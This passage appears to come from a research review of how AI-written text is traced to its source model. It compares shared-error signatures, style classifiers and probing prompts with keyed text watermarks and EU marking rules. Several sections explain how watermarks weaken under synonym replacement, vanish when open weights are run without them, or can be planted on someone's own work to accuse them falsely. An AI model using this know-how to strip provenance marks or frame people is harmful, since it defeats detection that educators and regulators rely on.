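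More accurate models agree with each other more when they are wrong. On the 71-model leaderboard, a shared developer raised agreement by about 2 percentage points, other things being equal. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more than two average ones. On the larger leaderboard, the effects were about 7 points for a shared developer and 5 for accuracy. Identifying a model by its wrong answers may therefore get harder as models improve, even when they still make enough mistakes to compare.

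### Lineage from shared errors

With thousands of shared mistakes, small differences in agreement can still reveal which models are related. Bradley compared 37 models on a test of more than 12,000 questions and gave each pair a z-score:

z = (observed matches − matches expected by chance) / standard deviation expected by chance

The lowest z-score was 2.97 and the median was 13.15, so every pair agreed more than random guessing would predict. A high z-score means that chance is a poor explanation for the agreement, but the agreement can still be small. In a typical pair, both models answered about 4,590 of the same questions wrong. If all of those questions had ten options, a z-score of 13.15 would mean that 17% of the wrong answers matched, compared with the 11% expected by chance.

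Bradley then grouped the models into a family tree by these scores. The main division was between proprietary and open models. Anthropic's models formed a group of their own, and the larger and smaller Llama models formed two neighbouring groups. Llama-3-70B-Instruct stood apart from every other model, including the version it was built on. A different grouping method gave less distinct clusters, and Bradley advises against reading the tree too exactly.

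Some of the apparent shared errors came from flaws in the test. On seven questions, at least 36 of the 37 models chose the same answer, which was marked wrong. On six of these, the official answer was mistaken or more than one option was right. An investigator who counted them as shared errors would mistake correct answers for evidence that the models are related.

Occasionally two models match so closely that the result needs a specific explanation. In Kim and colleagues' data, Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X v3, from the company Writer, chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the roughly 3,100 questions that both got wrong, differing on only about four. Even two closely related Llama models agreed on only 97%. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the Google and Writer models. The match is strong evidence of a connection, but that connection could be a shared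 underlying model or, say, a mix-up in the leaderboard's records.

For ordinary pairs, family makes much less difference. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested how often two models accept the same false statement. If p₁ and p₂ are their error rates on false statements and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the rate is:

P(both accept it) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

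One shared mistake is almost no evidence that two models are related. Gorbett and colleagues used classifiers that read models' internal activity instead of their written answers, and found an average error correlation of 0.36 within model families and 0.26 between them. If both error rates were 20%, that difference in correlation would lower the rate of shared error only from 9.8% to 8.2%. The measured rates were even closer, at 9.8% within families and 8.9% between them. With another type of classifier the order reversed, to 8.4% within families and 8.9% between them.

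Wrong answers that models share make attribution harder, but they can help with detection if people seldom give the same ones. These studies did not measure how often people do, and the rate could be high. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that four models from different families all gave the same wrong answer to 6 of 198 difficult science questions. The researchers set two of those questions aside and traced the errors on the other four to a convention or rule of thumb that the models shared. A chemistry student who had learned the same convention would probably make the same mistake.

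### Style fingerprints as a yardstick

Style is an alternative to mistakes for identifying which model wrote a text, with the advantage that every text has it. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, trained a simple classifier to identify which of eight models, each from a different family, had written an answer. The classifier used layout, grammar, word choice and a numerical summary of meaning. It was right 81.4% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

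The researchers then tried to remove the style. A language model paraphrased each answer, and a program cut words from both ends and deleted the formatting, capitals and punctuation. Accuracy fell to 55.9%. If the classifier's mistakes are spread evenly across the other seven families, its attribution has a likelihood ratio of about 31 against any one of them on the original answers and about 9 on the altered ones.

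Few error signatures identify a model from a single text as well as word choices do. The invented name "Elena Vasquez" is only about twice as likely to appear in text from Claude Sonnet 4 as in text from Opus 4.5, and a misaligned sum at best narrows the source to companies whose tokenizers split numbers in the same way. An invented name would probably survive a paraphrase, which is an advantage, but every text has word choices to compare and most have no invented experts or long sums.

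Style is also an imperfect way to identify a model. From 50 words of heavily altered text, the classifier was right only 22–27% of the time. Accuracy also depended on how much freedom the model had. In one set of prompts, it was 95% for arguments and advice but 36% when the model had to rewrite existing text. A draft that someone wrote and then asked a chatbot to polish therefore contains much less evidence of which chatbot they used. Pairs of related Llama models were also hard to tell apart, with 61–72% accuracy where guessing would give 50%.

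Attribution also becomes less accurate on new versions of a model. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Behind the Text?*, trained a system called ATLAS on one version from each of five model families, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. ATLAS was right 99.7% of the time on new texts from those versions, but 84.3% of the time on later versions, and 74.3% when the kind of text was also new.

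ATLAS adapts a separate copy of one language model to each model family's writing. It then computes the probability of every token in the disputed text under each copy, and limits how much any single token can count. In one comparison, this limit raised accuracy on later versions from 78.2% to 82.8%. On these unfamiliar versions, many small differences in token probability were a better guide than a few large ones, which is discouraging for error signatures because they depend on a few striking tokens.

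### Asking the model directly

An investigator who can question the suspected model can try to prompt a telling mistake. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) used requests such as "Name a random number between 1 and 100". No single answer is wrong, but a model that keeps giving the same one is failing to choose at random. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max answered 42 all 30 times it was asked. Claude Sonnet 5's answers clustered on 47, and Llama 3.3's on 53.

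Bruckner put ten such requests, in four languages, to 165 models. The whole exercise cost $34.44. To compare two models, Bruckner used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the distance between their answer frequencies, P and Q:

distance = H((P + Q) / 2) − (H(P) + H(Q)) / 2

H is entropy, which measures in bits how unpredictable the answers are. The distance is 0 if the frequencies are identical and 1 if the models never give the same answer. If one model always answers 42 and another answers 42 half the time and 47 the other half, the distance is 0.31.

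A model's nearest neighbour belonged to the same family 59.5% of the time, against 18.4% by chance. The method was better at checking a claimed identity, for example when a company pays for one model and suspects the seller is running a cheaper one. With all 40 combinations of request and language, Bruckner could set a threshold that rejected 7.3% of genuine models and accepted 7.3% of impostors. With eight combinations, or about 120 one-word answers, both rates were 10.6%.

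These error rates are low enough for screening but too high to justify an accusation. If 5% of sellers substituted another model, about 60% of the alarms from the full test would be false. The same model can also behave differently on different companies' servers. In 10 of 34 such comparisons, the two sets of answers differed more than those from the most similar pairs of different models.

Writer's Palmyra X5, a later model than the one in Kim and colleagues' study, was as close to an openly available Qwen model as two halves of one model's answers usually are to each other. Bruckner presents this as a statistical anomaly, not an accusation. Further training can also hide a real relationship. An Nvidia model built on Llama 3.3 was closer to Qwen's models than to any Llama model.

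The method is of little use on a finished essay because the pattern appears only over many answers, and an essay contains at most one "random" number. Bruckner also had to exclude models that always reason before they answer.

### When the true source is not among the candidates

Most attribution tests use a fixed list of candidates that includes the right one, but a real investigator can't be sure the list is complete. A classifier that must choose among eight families will name one of them even if the text came from a ninth. If 20% of the texts came from unlisted models, the 81.4% accuracy that Modarres and colleagues reported would fall to about 65%.

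The wrong verdicts can also be consistent. Ko and colleagues limited a version of ATLAS to three candidates, GPT, Claude and Gemini, and tested it on texts from other companies' models. It assigned 85.2% of the texts from Kimi-K2.6 to Claude and 90.6% of those from DeepSeek-V4-Pro to GPT. An investigator who ran it on ten Kimi texts would probably get "Claude" for eight or nine of them and might take the agreement as confirmation.

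Adding a "none of these" answer didn't solve the problem. Ko and colleagues counted a text as unexplained if none of the three adaptations made it more probable than the original language model did. This test caught 68% of the texts from one unrelated model, Falcon3, and 75% of those from another, Granite. For Kimi, DeepSeek and five other recent models, it caught at most 0.4%.

The resemblance may come from distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's output. ATLAS identified the right teacher for all six models whose teacher was publicly known, assigning 63–94% of each model's texts to that teacher. But no public evidence establishes that Kimi was distilled from Claude. Training on web pages that contain Claude's writing might have a similar effect.

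Very long texts don't remove the difficulty either. For *MultiGhostBench*, Greco, Shetty and colleagues (2026) collected 928 books by five models in six languages, averaging about 59,000 words each. They trained several methods on four of the models and tested them on books by the fifth, where the correct response was to decline to name a source. Each method declined when its confidence fell below a set threshold.

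With more training books, a simple method based on short sequences of text became the best at this in five of the six languages, while a neural classifier got worse in Italian, Chinese and English. Greco and colleagues suggest the classifier had become overconfident and assigned the unfamiliar books to models it knew. A high confidence score may therefore show only that a text resembles one candidate more than the others.

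Invented names can be just as misleading. Brzozowski and Chung found a paper on ResearchGate about agricultural extension whose listed authors include both Aris Thorne and Elena Vasquez. A list of known names would point to both Gemini and Claude. Somebody may have used both models, or a third model may have learned the names from their output.

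## Error signatures and watermarks compared

An investigator who finds "Elena Vasquez" in a text has to estimate how often each model produces that name. A developer can make such estimates unnecessary by adding a text watermark, a deliberate pattern in how the model picks words that somebody with a secret key can later test for. By December 2026, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had all announced or introduced text watermarks in their products.

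### Counting favoured tokens

In 2023 Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed the design that most explanations start from. It works in three steps:

1. Before each token, the software combines a secret key with the text just before it and uses the result to mark part of the vocabulary as favoured ("green"). The choice looks random and keeps changing.
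2. The software raises the probabilities of the favoured tokens slightly, then picks a token as usual.
3. To test a text, a program with the key works out which tokens were favoured at each position and counts how many of them the text contains.

Suppose a model has written "The weather today was cold and", and gives "overcast" a 50% chance of coming next, "grey" 30% and "damp" 20%. The key marks only "grey" as favoured, and the software doubles the weight of favoured tokens. The weights become 50, 60 and 20, which raises the chance of "grey" from 30% to 46%. In a different sentence, the key might mark "overcast" instead.

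The test compares the number of favoured tokens with the number expected by chance:

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here g is the number of favoured tokens in the text, T is the total number of tokens and γ is the share of the vocabulary that the key favours. The numerator is how far g exceeds the average for an unmarked text. The denominator is the standard deviation, the typical size of chance variation.

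If the key favours half the vocabulary, an unmarked text of 200 tokens is expected to contain 100 favoured tokens, with a standard deviation of √50, or 7.07. A text of that length with 130 favoured tokens has a z of 30 / 7.07, or about 4.2. An unmarked text would score this high about once in 90,000 times. In the table, the favoured share stays at 65% and only the length changes.

| Tokens | Favoured tokens | z | Approximate chance of this in unmarked text |
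|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 26 | 1.9 | 3% |
| 100 | 65 | 3.0 | 1 in 740 |
| 200 | 130 | 4.2 | 1 in 90,000 |
| 400 | 260 | 6.0 | 1 in a billion |

Many tokens add nothing to a watermark's signal because only one word would fit. Every's *Claude's Text Watermarking, Explained* (2026) gives an invented 55-word paragraph in which only eight words could easily have been different. The watermarked version matches the key on seven of the eight, and an ordinary version matches on four. Eight choices are too few for a reliable test, since unmarked text would match on seven or more by chance about 3.5% of the time.

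### Watermarks that keep the model's probabilities

A watermark that favours some tokens changes the model's probabilities, which could make the writing worse. *A Statistical Framework of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Li, Ruan and colleagues, 2024) describes designs that avoid this. A model needs random numbers to choose between words, and these designs derive the numbers from the watermark's key.

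Their simplest example is a model with only two tokens, 0 and 1. At each step the key and the earlier text produce a number ζ between 0 and 1. The software writes 0 if ζ is no bigger than the model's probability for 0, and otherwise writes 1. Over many steps, each token appears as often as it would have without the watermark. But a detector that can recalculate ζ will notice that the 1s coincide with high values. With w for the token, it adds up:

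S = Σ (2w − 1)(2ζ − 1)

The terms average zero in human text and 2 × P(0) × P(1) in watermarked text. The watermarked average is 0.5 when the two tokens are equally likely, 0.095 when one has a 95% chance, and zero when one is certain. A text in which every choice has a 95% favorite would need about 28 times as many tokens as a text of even choices to give an equally strong result.

This is why watermarks are weak in mathematics, computer code and plain statements of fact. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of Isaac Newton's *Principia*, where the next word has to be "Mathematica". Confabulation may be an exception, because a model that invents a date or a title has several plausible continuations. An invented reference may therefore carry more of the watermark than a real one that the model knows well, though this is deduced from the mathematics, not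 measured.

Scott Aaronson, then at OpenAI, proposed a version for full vocabularies in 2022. The key gives every token a number U between 0 and 1, and the software picks the token with the highest value of U^(1/P), where P is the token's probability. For example, if "overcast" (50%) gets 0.6, "grey" (30%) gets 0.5 and "damp" (20%) gets 0.9, the values are 0.36, 0.10 and 0.59, so the software writes "damp". The detector checks whether the tokens in a text have unusually high numbers. Li and colleagues proved that Aaronson's original test was not the most powerful possible and derived a better one.

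SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024, chooses each token through a small tournament. The software draws several candidates using the model's own probabilities, so a likely token can be drawn more than once, and pairs them off. In each round, the key gives every token a 0 or a 1, and a 1 beats a 0, with ties settled at random.

Suppose the candidates are "overcast", "grey", "overcast" and "damp". In the first round, only "grey" has a value of 1, so it beats the first "overcast". The second "overcast" ties with "damp" and wins on a coin toss. In the second round, the key gives "overcast" a 1 and "grey" a 0, so the software writes "overcast". The detector recalculates these values for every word in the finished text. They average about a half in unmarked text and more in marked text.

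According to Anthropic, which uses a version of SynthID-Text, Google DeepMind tested the watermark on some answers from its Gemini chatbot. Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings for these answers did not differ significantly from ratings for unmarked ones. In a separate controlled study, people who compared marked and unmarked answers side by side saw no difference in quality.

These tests are good evidence that ordinary users won't notice the watermark, but they don't measure how well it survives editing. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words* argues that watermarking will sometimes make a model choose a less precise word. That criticism applies better to designs that favour certain tokens. Averaged over keys, SynthID-Text and Aaronson's method leave the less precise word as likely as it would be without the watermark.

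### OpenAI's textGrain

OpenAI announced its own design, textGrain, on October 5, 2026. Its first author, Li Xiang, explained it to *China Science Daily* (2026) using a sentence that could end in "warm" or "cold", each with a 50% chance. Half of all keys raise the chance of "warm" to 70%, and the other half lower it to 30%. Averaged over keys, the two words remain equally likely. Both words also remain possible under any given key, so the model can still give different answers to the same question.

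A single word of this kind is very weak evidence. If the key favours "warm", the likelihood ratio is 0.7 / 0.5, or 1.4, when the text uses "warm", and 0.3 / 0.5, or 0.6, when it uses "cold". But if a text contains 100 such choices and 70 of them match the key, the combined ratio is 1.4^70 × 0.6^30, or about 3,700.

Multiplying the probabilities is justified for a watermark because the key makes the choices practically independent, while mistakes are often related to one another. A watermark relies on many weak clues whose probabilities the developer controls, whereas an error signature usually depends on one striking clue whose probability investigators have to estimate.

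### Which text carries a watermark in December 2026

Google has watermarked text from Gemini since 2024, according to Every. Anthropic's watermark applies worldwide, including when customers use Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services. *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists all of Anthropic's current models and several older ones as watermarked. For six of the older models, the watermark may be unreliable if a customer changes the settings that control how randomly the model picks words.

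The list doesn't include Claude Sonnet 4, the version that produced "Elena Vasquez" most often. A watermark test would also find nothing in text that Anthropic's other models wrote before the company added the watermark. An invented name is weak evidence, but it may be the only one of the two kinds available for such text.

*OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that OpenAI planned to mark eligible text from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex only in the European Union. Businesses that build products on OpenAI's models can turn the watermark on anywhere in the world, but it is off by default. The lack of a watermark in an American student's essay is therefore very weak evidence that the student didn't use ChatGPT.

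The companies introduced these marks largely because of the EU's AI Act. Article 50(2) requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable as AI-generated. The duty took effect on August 2, 2026. Systems already on the EU market had until December 2 to comply, according to *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* (Ball, 2026).

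About 190 organisations have signed a code of practice that sets out how to meet the duty. It asks providers to mark generated text longer than 200 tokens, or about 150 words. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, defended this threshold by arguing that watermarking harms quality only in very short texts (interview summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*). The threshold also makes statistical sense, because short texts rarely contain enough choices for a reliable test.

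Stan (2026) points out in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks* that an article written entirely by AI can still appear without a label visible to readers, despite the EU AI Act's duty to mark text. The Act also exempts text that a model has only proofread, although such text could still contain Claude's watermark.

Most people can't test for these watermarks either. Anthropic offers its detector to eligible organisations such as regulators, fact-checkers, researchers and educational institutions, and to some businesses. OpenAI considers applications from researchers and expert organisations case by case, and says it has kept its detector off the public web partly because it could miss watermarks or give false positives. Aaronson told EUobserver he was gratified to see the law pass but disappointed that the public had no effective detection tools (Byrne, 2026, *Despite the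 EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise*). By contrast, anyone with an internet connection can look up a suspicious reference.

### The two methods point by point

*Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides methods for identifying a source into those that test for a mark somebody added with a key and those that look for characteristics the source already has. Watermarks belong to the first group, and error signatures fit the second. The table compares them for finished text.

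| | Error signature | Watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's cooperation | Unnecessary | Needed to add the mark and usually to test for it |
| Models with downloadable weights | Works if the model makes the mistake | Whoever runs the model can usually leave the mark out |
| Text from before marking began | Works | Doesn't work |
| False positives | Depend on how often people make the mistake, which is rarely known | The tester can choose the rate in advance |
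| Length of text | One line can be enough, but most texts contain no telling mistake | Usually a few hundred tokens |
| Light editing | Survives unless the editor changes the mistake | Gets weaker, sometimes quickly |
| Paraphrase | Invented names and references will probably survive | Often disappears |
| Translation | Invented names and wrong figures will probably survive | Disappears, but a marked model adds its own mark if it does the translating |
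| Fact-check | Disappears | Mostly survives |
| Forgery | Easy | Difficult to imitate without the key, but people can get a real mark onto human work |
| Naming the source | Rarely narrows it to one company | Names the company, but not the user |

### False positives

Li and colleagues treat watermark detection as a choice between two hypotheses, that a person wrote the text or that a watermarked model did. They use the watermark's key to design a test whose score has a known distribution for human text, whatever its subject. The tester can therefore choose a false positive rate and calculate the threshold from it. With an error signature, the investigator has to estimate the false positive rate by collecting human texts and counting how many are wrongly flagged.

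OpenAI's published tests aimed for a false positive rate of 1%. The detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token psychology passages and 95% of 400-token ones, but in substantially fewer mathematics passages. A positive result on a 400-token psychology passage therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 95. If 10% of the essays in a pile carried the watermark, a flagged essay would have a 91% chance of being one of them.

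A 1% false positive rate still means wrongly flagging about two of 200 honest students. With a longer text, a company could set a much stricter threshold. In the 400-token example with 65% favoured tokens, a threshold that wrongly flagged one unmarked text in a million would still catch about 90% of marked ones. Nobody has established a false positive rate anywhere near that low for an error signature, because doing so would require checking millions of human documents.

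The mathematical guarantee assumes that the numbers from the key behave like independent random numbers. If the numbers depend only on the preceding few words, a repeated phrase produces the same numbers again, and the detector can count one chance match several times. A well-designed detector has to allow for such repetition.

Testing with several companies' detectors also increases the risk of a false alarm. Each company has its own key, so a teacher who doesn't know which chatbot a student might have used has to try them all. If five independent tests each have a 1% false alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm on an honest essay is 4.9%. Examiners who compare every pair of students in a class face the same problem.

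A correct positive can also lead to a false accusation. When the first announcements appeared, Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that a press release written by a person could carry an AI mark after Claude had tidied or translated it. Anthropic replied two days later that proofreading usually leaves too few of Claude's words for the watermark to be detected, but confirmed that translations carry the mark because Claude chooses every word. A student who wrote an essay in Farsi and translated it with Claude would have a genuine watermark on their own work. As with the mistranslated "vegetative electron microscopy", the investigator would do better to ask for the Farsi draft.

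A negative result is useful only if most of the likely sources use the watermark. Suppose 30% of AI-written essays come from a product that uses the watermark, and the detector catches 95% of those. It would still miss 71.5% of all AI-written essays. The likelihood ratio for a negative result would be about 0.7, which is only weak evidence that a student worked without AI.

### Rewording and fact-checking

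OpenAI also tested the effect of replacing words with synonyms. In 400-token texts, replacing 10% of the words reduced the detection rate from 92% to 66%, and replacing 25% reduced it to 17%. At the 1% false positive rate, replacing 25% would lower the likelihood ratio of a positive result from 92 to 17. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarking and detection "early technologies with significant limitations".

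Detection falls this quickly partly because each token's test depends on the tokens before it. If the favoured list for a token depends on the previous three, changing one token spoils the test for that token and the next three. Changing a tenth of the tokens at random therefore leaves only 66% (0.9^4) with their part of the signal, and changing a quarter leaves only 32%.

In the example with 200 tokens and 130 favoured ones, a test with a 1% false positive rate would catch about 98% of unedited texts, 68% of texts with a tenth of their tokens changed and 16% of texts with a quarter changed. These figures are close to OpenAI's partly by luck, since textGrain is a different design and OpenAI's passages were longer. But the calculation shows how changing a quarter of a text's tokens can prevent the test from detecting the watermark in most cases.

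An invented reference would probably survive the same treatment, because somebody who replaces ordinary words with synonyms has no reason to change an author's name or a paper's title. Even professional editing often leaves such errors in place, as Zhao and colleagues found when they traced preprints to their published versions.

Fact-checking can remove an error signature while leaving a watermark largely intact. Suppose a 400-token text with 260 favoured tokens contains one invented reference, 25 tokens long. Deleting the reference removes the error signature, but if the remaining text has the same share of favoured tokens, the watermark's z-score falls only from 6.0 to 5.8. The drop is small because the favoured tokens are spread throughout the text and the edit affects only one place.

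The two methods therefore tend to catch different people. A lawyer who checks every case but keeps the AI's wording removes the false citations and leaves the watermark. A student who rewords an essay to hide its origin but never looks up the sources may remove the watermark and leave the false citations. Pasting a long answer without reading it may leave both kinds of evidence, while checking the facts and rewriting every sentence may remove both. Anthropic says it is arguable whether text is still AI-generated after someone has replaced every word.

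Comparing the two methods only on "robustness" would hide these differences. Liu and colleagues separate ordinary changes, such as routine paraphrasing, from deliberate attempts to remove or fake a watermark. Fact-checking, which can remove error signatures, is an ordinary change because conscientious authors do it whether or not they want to hide anything. Checking references is the easiest way to remove invented ones, and universities and courts want authors to do it, whereas rewording a text only to defeat a detector has no comparable benefit.

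### Missing watermarks, forgeries and the source's name

Most text watermarks work through the software that picks each token, not through what the model has learned. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can therefore run it with software that doesn't add the watermark. The Apache Software Foundation's *EU AI Act and copyright* tells contributors to open-source projects that the marking duty applies to those who build and distribute AI systems. This duty may lead more open systems to mark text by default, but it doesn't stop users from changing the software.

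Error signatures don't have this weakness, because a model makes its usual mistakes wherever it runs. However, an investigator may not be able to tell which open model made them.

Error signatures are much easier to forge than watermarks. Anyone can type a made-up reference, a chatbot's tracking tag or the name Elena Vasquez into somebody else's document, but forging a believable watermark requires hundreds of word choices that match a secret key. Geng and Poibeau note that researchers have nevertheless investigated ways to imitate a watermark without being given the key. Companies must consider this risk when deciding who may use their detectors, since unlimited tests could help someone learn how the mark works.

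Cryptographers have designed watermarks that anyone can check with a public key but only the holder of a private key can create. Such a scheme would make public testing safer, but someone could still ask a watermarked model to rework another person's writing, then use the genuine watermark in the result to falsely accuse that person of using AI.

A genuine watermark identifies the company whose model produced the text far better than most errors do. Claude's key can't detect text from another company's model, and OpenAI's detector detects only OpenAI watermarks. Neither identifies the user, and Anthropic's watermark can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited.

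Experiments have found that a model trained on watermarked text can inherit a detectable trace of the watermark. That trace would help a company discover that a competitor had copied its model's output. But it could make it harder for an investigator to tell which model wrote a single document, as with the models whose style ATLAS assigned to Claude or GPT. An inherited trace would probably be weaker than the original watermark.

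### Detectors that use neither

Statistical detectors such as Pangram look for patterns of wording and probability that distinguish AI text from human text. They do not need a watermark key or an error in the text, so they can test text from any company's models, but their results depend heavily on which model wrote it. Geng and Poibeau cite a 2024 test in which a detector called Binoculars had an AUC of 0.55 on text from Claude, barely better than guessing, and at least 0.88 on text from several other models. They also cite evidence that small changes to a model's settings can severely reduce accuracy, and that detection gets worse as people revise the text.

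False positive rates vary too. In one 2023 test, a detector flagged up to 8% of genuine research abstracts. Even if it had caught every AI-written abstract, the likelihood ratio would have been only about 12. Newer detectors may do much better, but the Stanford study of court complaints found that even in 2026 their results can depend heavily on settings. Geng and Poibeau conclude that people should treat detector results as a reference, not decisive evidence.

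### An experiment that could compare them

No published study appears to have tested error signatures and watermarks on the same texts. The comparison above combines separate studies, which used different models, subjects and kinds of editing. It can't show how often one method would catch a text the other missed.

OpenAI's option for business customers would make a direct test fairly easy. Researchers could request 1,000 short reports with references from a model with the watermark on and 1,000 with it off. They could add 1,000 from a model with downloadable weights and 3,000 written by people under supervision. Each report would need to be long enough for the watermark test.

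They would then make six versions of every report: one unchanged, one lightly edited, one paraphrased, one translated, one fact-checked, and one both paraphrased and fact-checked. People who didn't know the source would check each version for mistakes on a list chosen in advance. The company, or an approved research group, would run the watermark detector on the same versions.

The 3,000 human reports matter as much as the AI ones. If a mistake appeared in none of them, the researchers could be 95% confident that its true rate in such reports was below about 0.1%. They could also set the watermark test to the same false positive rate as the error-signature test, so that neither method gained an advantage by wrongly flagging more human reports.

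The most useful result would be how much the two methods overlap. Suppose that after editing, the watermark test caught 17% of the AI reports and the error test caught 30%. If the results were independent, using both tests would catch about 42%. If the error test also caught every report that the watermark test caught, the total would stay at 30%.

The researchers should also run the test with prompts that don't request references. Naser's models supplied references only when asked, so an experiment that always asks for them would overstate how useful invented references are in ordinary essays.

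## What happens as models make fewer mistakes

A comparison of error signatures and watermarks would soon go out of date, because developers keep trying to remove their models' mistakes. In 2021 those mistakes were still easy to find. In *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?*, Dou, Forbes and colleagues (2021) trained paid workers to mark problems in short paragraphs, using a scheme called Scarecrow. Each paragraph continued the opening sentence of a real news article. Some continuations were the journalist's own, and the rest came from GPT-3, two sizes of GPT-2, and Grover, a model trained on news. Ten workers read each of the 1,300 paragraphs without knowing its source, and together they marked more than 41,000 stretches of text.

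| Type of problem | Example or meaning | Trend from GPT-2 to GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedic | Justin Trudeau as prime minister of Japan | Fell |
| Commonsense | A dress made at a spa | Fell |
| Incoherent | Confusing in some other way | Fell |
| Off-prompt | Unrelated to the opening sentence, or contradicts it | Levelled off |
| Bad math | £1,000 converted to $18,868 | Levelled off |
| Grammar and usage | Missing, extra or wrong words | Levelled off |
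| Self-contradiction | Layoffs planned, but no cut in hours | Rose in some larger models |
| Redundant | The same idea repeated | Rose in some larger models |
| Needs Google | A claim the reader would have to look up | Most common in human text |
| Technical jargon | "Photovoltaic" | Most common in human text |

The smallest model rarely contradicted itself, probably because its text was too incoherent to contain clear claims. Larger models made clearer claims and then contradicted them.

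With its best settings, GPT-3 received about as many error marks as the journalists did. One of the researchers checked 160 marks by hand and estimated that 48% of the marks on GPT-3's text were real mistakes, compared with 9% on human text. By that estimate, GPT-3 still made about five times as many real mistakes, but readers could no longer see the difference by counting apparent errors.

Nobody seems to have repeated Scarecrow on current models, but other evidence suggests that most of the mistakes a reader could spot unaided have become rare. Chatbots seldom misspell words, and GPT-5.5 gets nearly all short sums right. GPT-3 sometimes answered an opening question with more questions, but later training in following instructions has largely stopped this. But invented references and experts would mostly have gone under Scarecrow's "needs Google" label, which Dou and colleagues did not count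 as an error. They told workers not to look anything up, and their example for the label was a doctor who supposedly ran a mental health foundation.

### How much text a rare mistake requires

Suppose a model makes a certain mistake λ times per thousand words on average, and each occurrence is independent of the others. The chance of at least one in a text of n thousand words is:

P(at least one) = 1 − e^(−λn)

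This reaches 95% when e^(−λn) falls to 0.05, which happens when λn is about 3. The text therefore has to be about 3/λ thousand words long.

| Mistakes per 1,000 words | Chance of at least one in a 1,000-word essay | Words needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 3,000 |
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 30,000 |
| 0.01 | 1% | 300,000 |

Few students submit 30,000 words at once, and somebody would have to check all of that text. If mistakes come in clusters of three, as when one wrong date leads to two more, the investigator needs three times as much text.

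A long text also gives a person more chances to make the same mistake. Suppose a model makes a mistake 0.1 times per thousand words and a person makes it 0.01 times. In 30,000 words, the model has a 95% chance of making it at least once and the person has a 26% chance, so the likelihood ratio for finding it at least once is only about 3.7. Counting the mistakes is much more informative, because the ratio is about 22 for two or more and 160 for three or more, although the model makes three or more in only 58% of texts this long.

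### Two theoretical results

Two papers from 2023 seem to disagree about whether detection can survive as models improve. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved a limit on every possible detector. It depends on the total variation distance (TV), which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two sources give to the same set of texts. The distance is 0 if the sources write identically and 1 if they never produce the same text. The limit is:

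AUC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

If the total variation distance between AI and human text is 0.5, a detector's AUC can be at most 0.875, and at a distance of 0.1 it can be at most 0.595. The share of AI texts a detector catches also can't exceed its false positive rate plus the distance, so catching 90% of AI texts while wrongly flagging 1% of human ones requires a distance of at least 0.89.

This limit applies to performance across all texts, so a single clue can still be strong evidence. Suppose a mistake appears in 5% of AI texts and 0.1% of human ones. If a detector looks only for this mistake, the distance between AI and human texts is 0.049, which caps its AUC at about 0.55. But in a text that contains the mistake, the likelihood ratio is 50 in favor of AI authorship.

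The pessimistic conclusion also assumes that better models write more like people. Sadasivan and colleagues supported this with two experiments, one on small networks that learned an artificial language and one on GPT-2 text with the whole vocabulary merged into five groups. In both, larger models came closer to the original text. This is weak evidence about chatbots, because their later training rewards helpful answers rather than resemblance to human writing. That training can make their writing less like people's, and it may be why lighthouses appear in half of AI stories.

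Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accepted the limit for a single sample but showed that more samples raise it. If δ is the distance for one sample and ε is the AUC required, the number of samples needed is on the order of:

n ≈ (1/δ²) × log(1/(1 − ε))

Detection therefore remains possible in principle while any difference remains, but a difference one-tenth as large could require 100 times as much text. In the table above, a mistake one-tenth as common requires only ten times as much, because the mistake has to appear only once. A single occurrence would be enough to identify the text as AI-generated if people never made that mistake. The 1/δ² rule is for features that both sources share but use at different rates, such as the word "it" appearing slightly more often in one than in the other.

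In a test on GPT-2 text, giving a simple classifier two passages from the same source instead of one raised its AUC from 0.73 to 0.97. If the scores for each class followed a bell curve, a second independent passage would have raised the AUC only to about 0.81, so the pairs probably also helped the classifier in some other way.

The optimistic result has its own assumptions. The best possible detector requires the exact probability of each text from each source, which no investigator has. The samples must all come from the same source, but people edit AI text and mix it with their own. The basic formula also assumes that samples are independent. Chakraborty and colleagues extended it to related samples, such as sentences on one topic, and found that these increase the amount of text needed.

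The 2023 survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* reconciles the two papers by pointing out that the pessimistic one doesn't account for how much text is available. A suspicious social media account may have thousands of posts, but an instructor with one essay can't collect a hundred more from the same chatbot session, and the student's earlier essays may have a different source.

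### References from successive models

Measured error rates have fallen, but not steadily. The best series of measurements covers references that models were asked to provide without web search, and the fairest comparisons come from studies that gave older and newer models the same task. Naser cites a 2023 study in which Walters and Wilder asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for short literature reviews. The table adds Naser's own results and those of Topaz and colleagues, who tested models released from 2023 to 2026.

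| Study | Earlier or wider group | Invented | Later group | Invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
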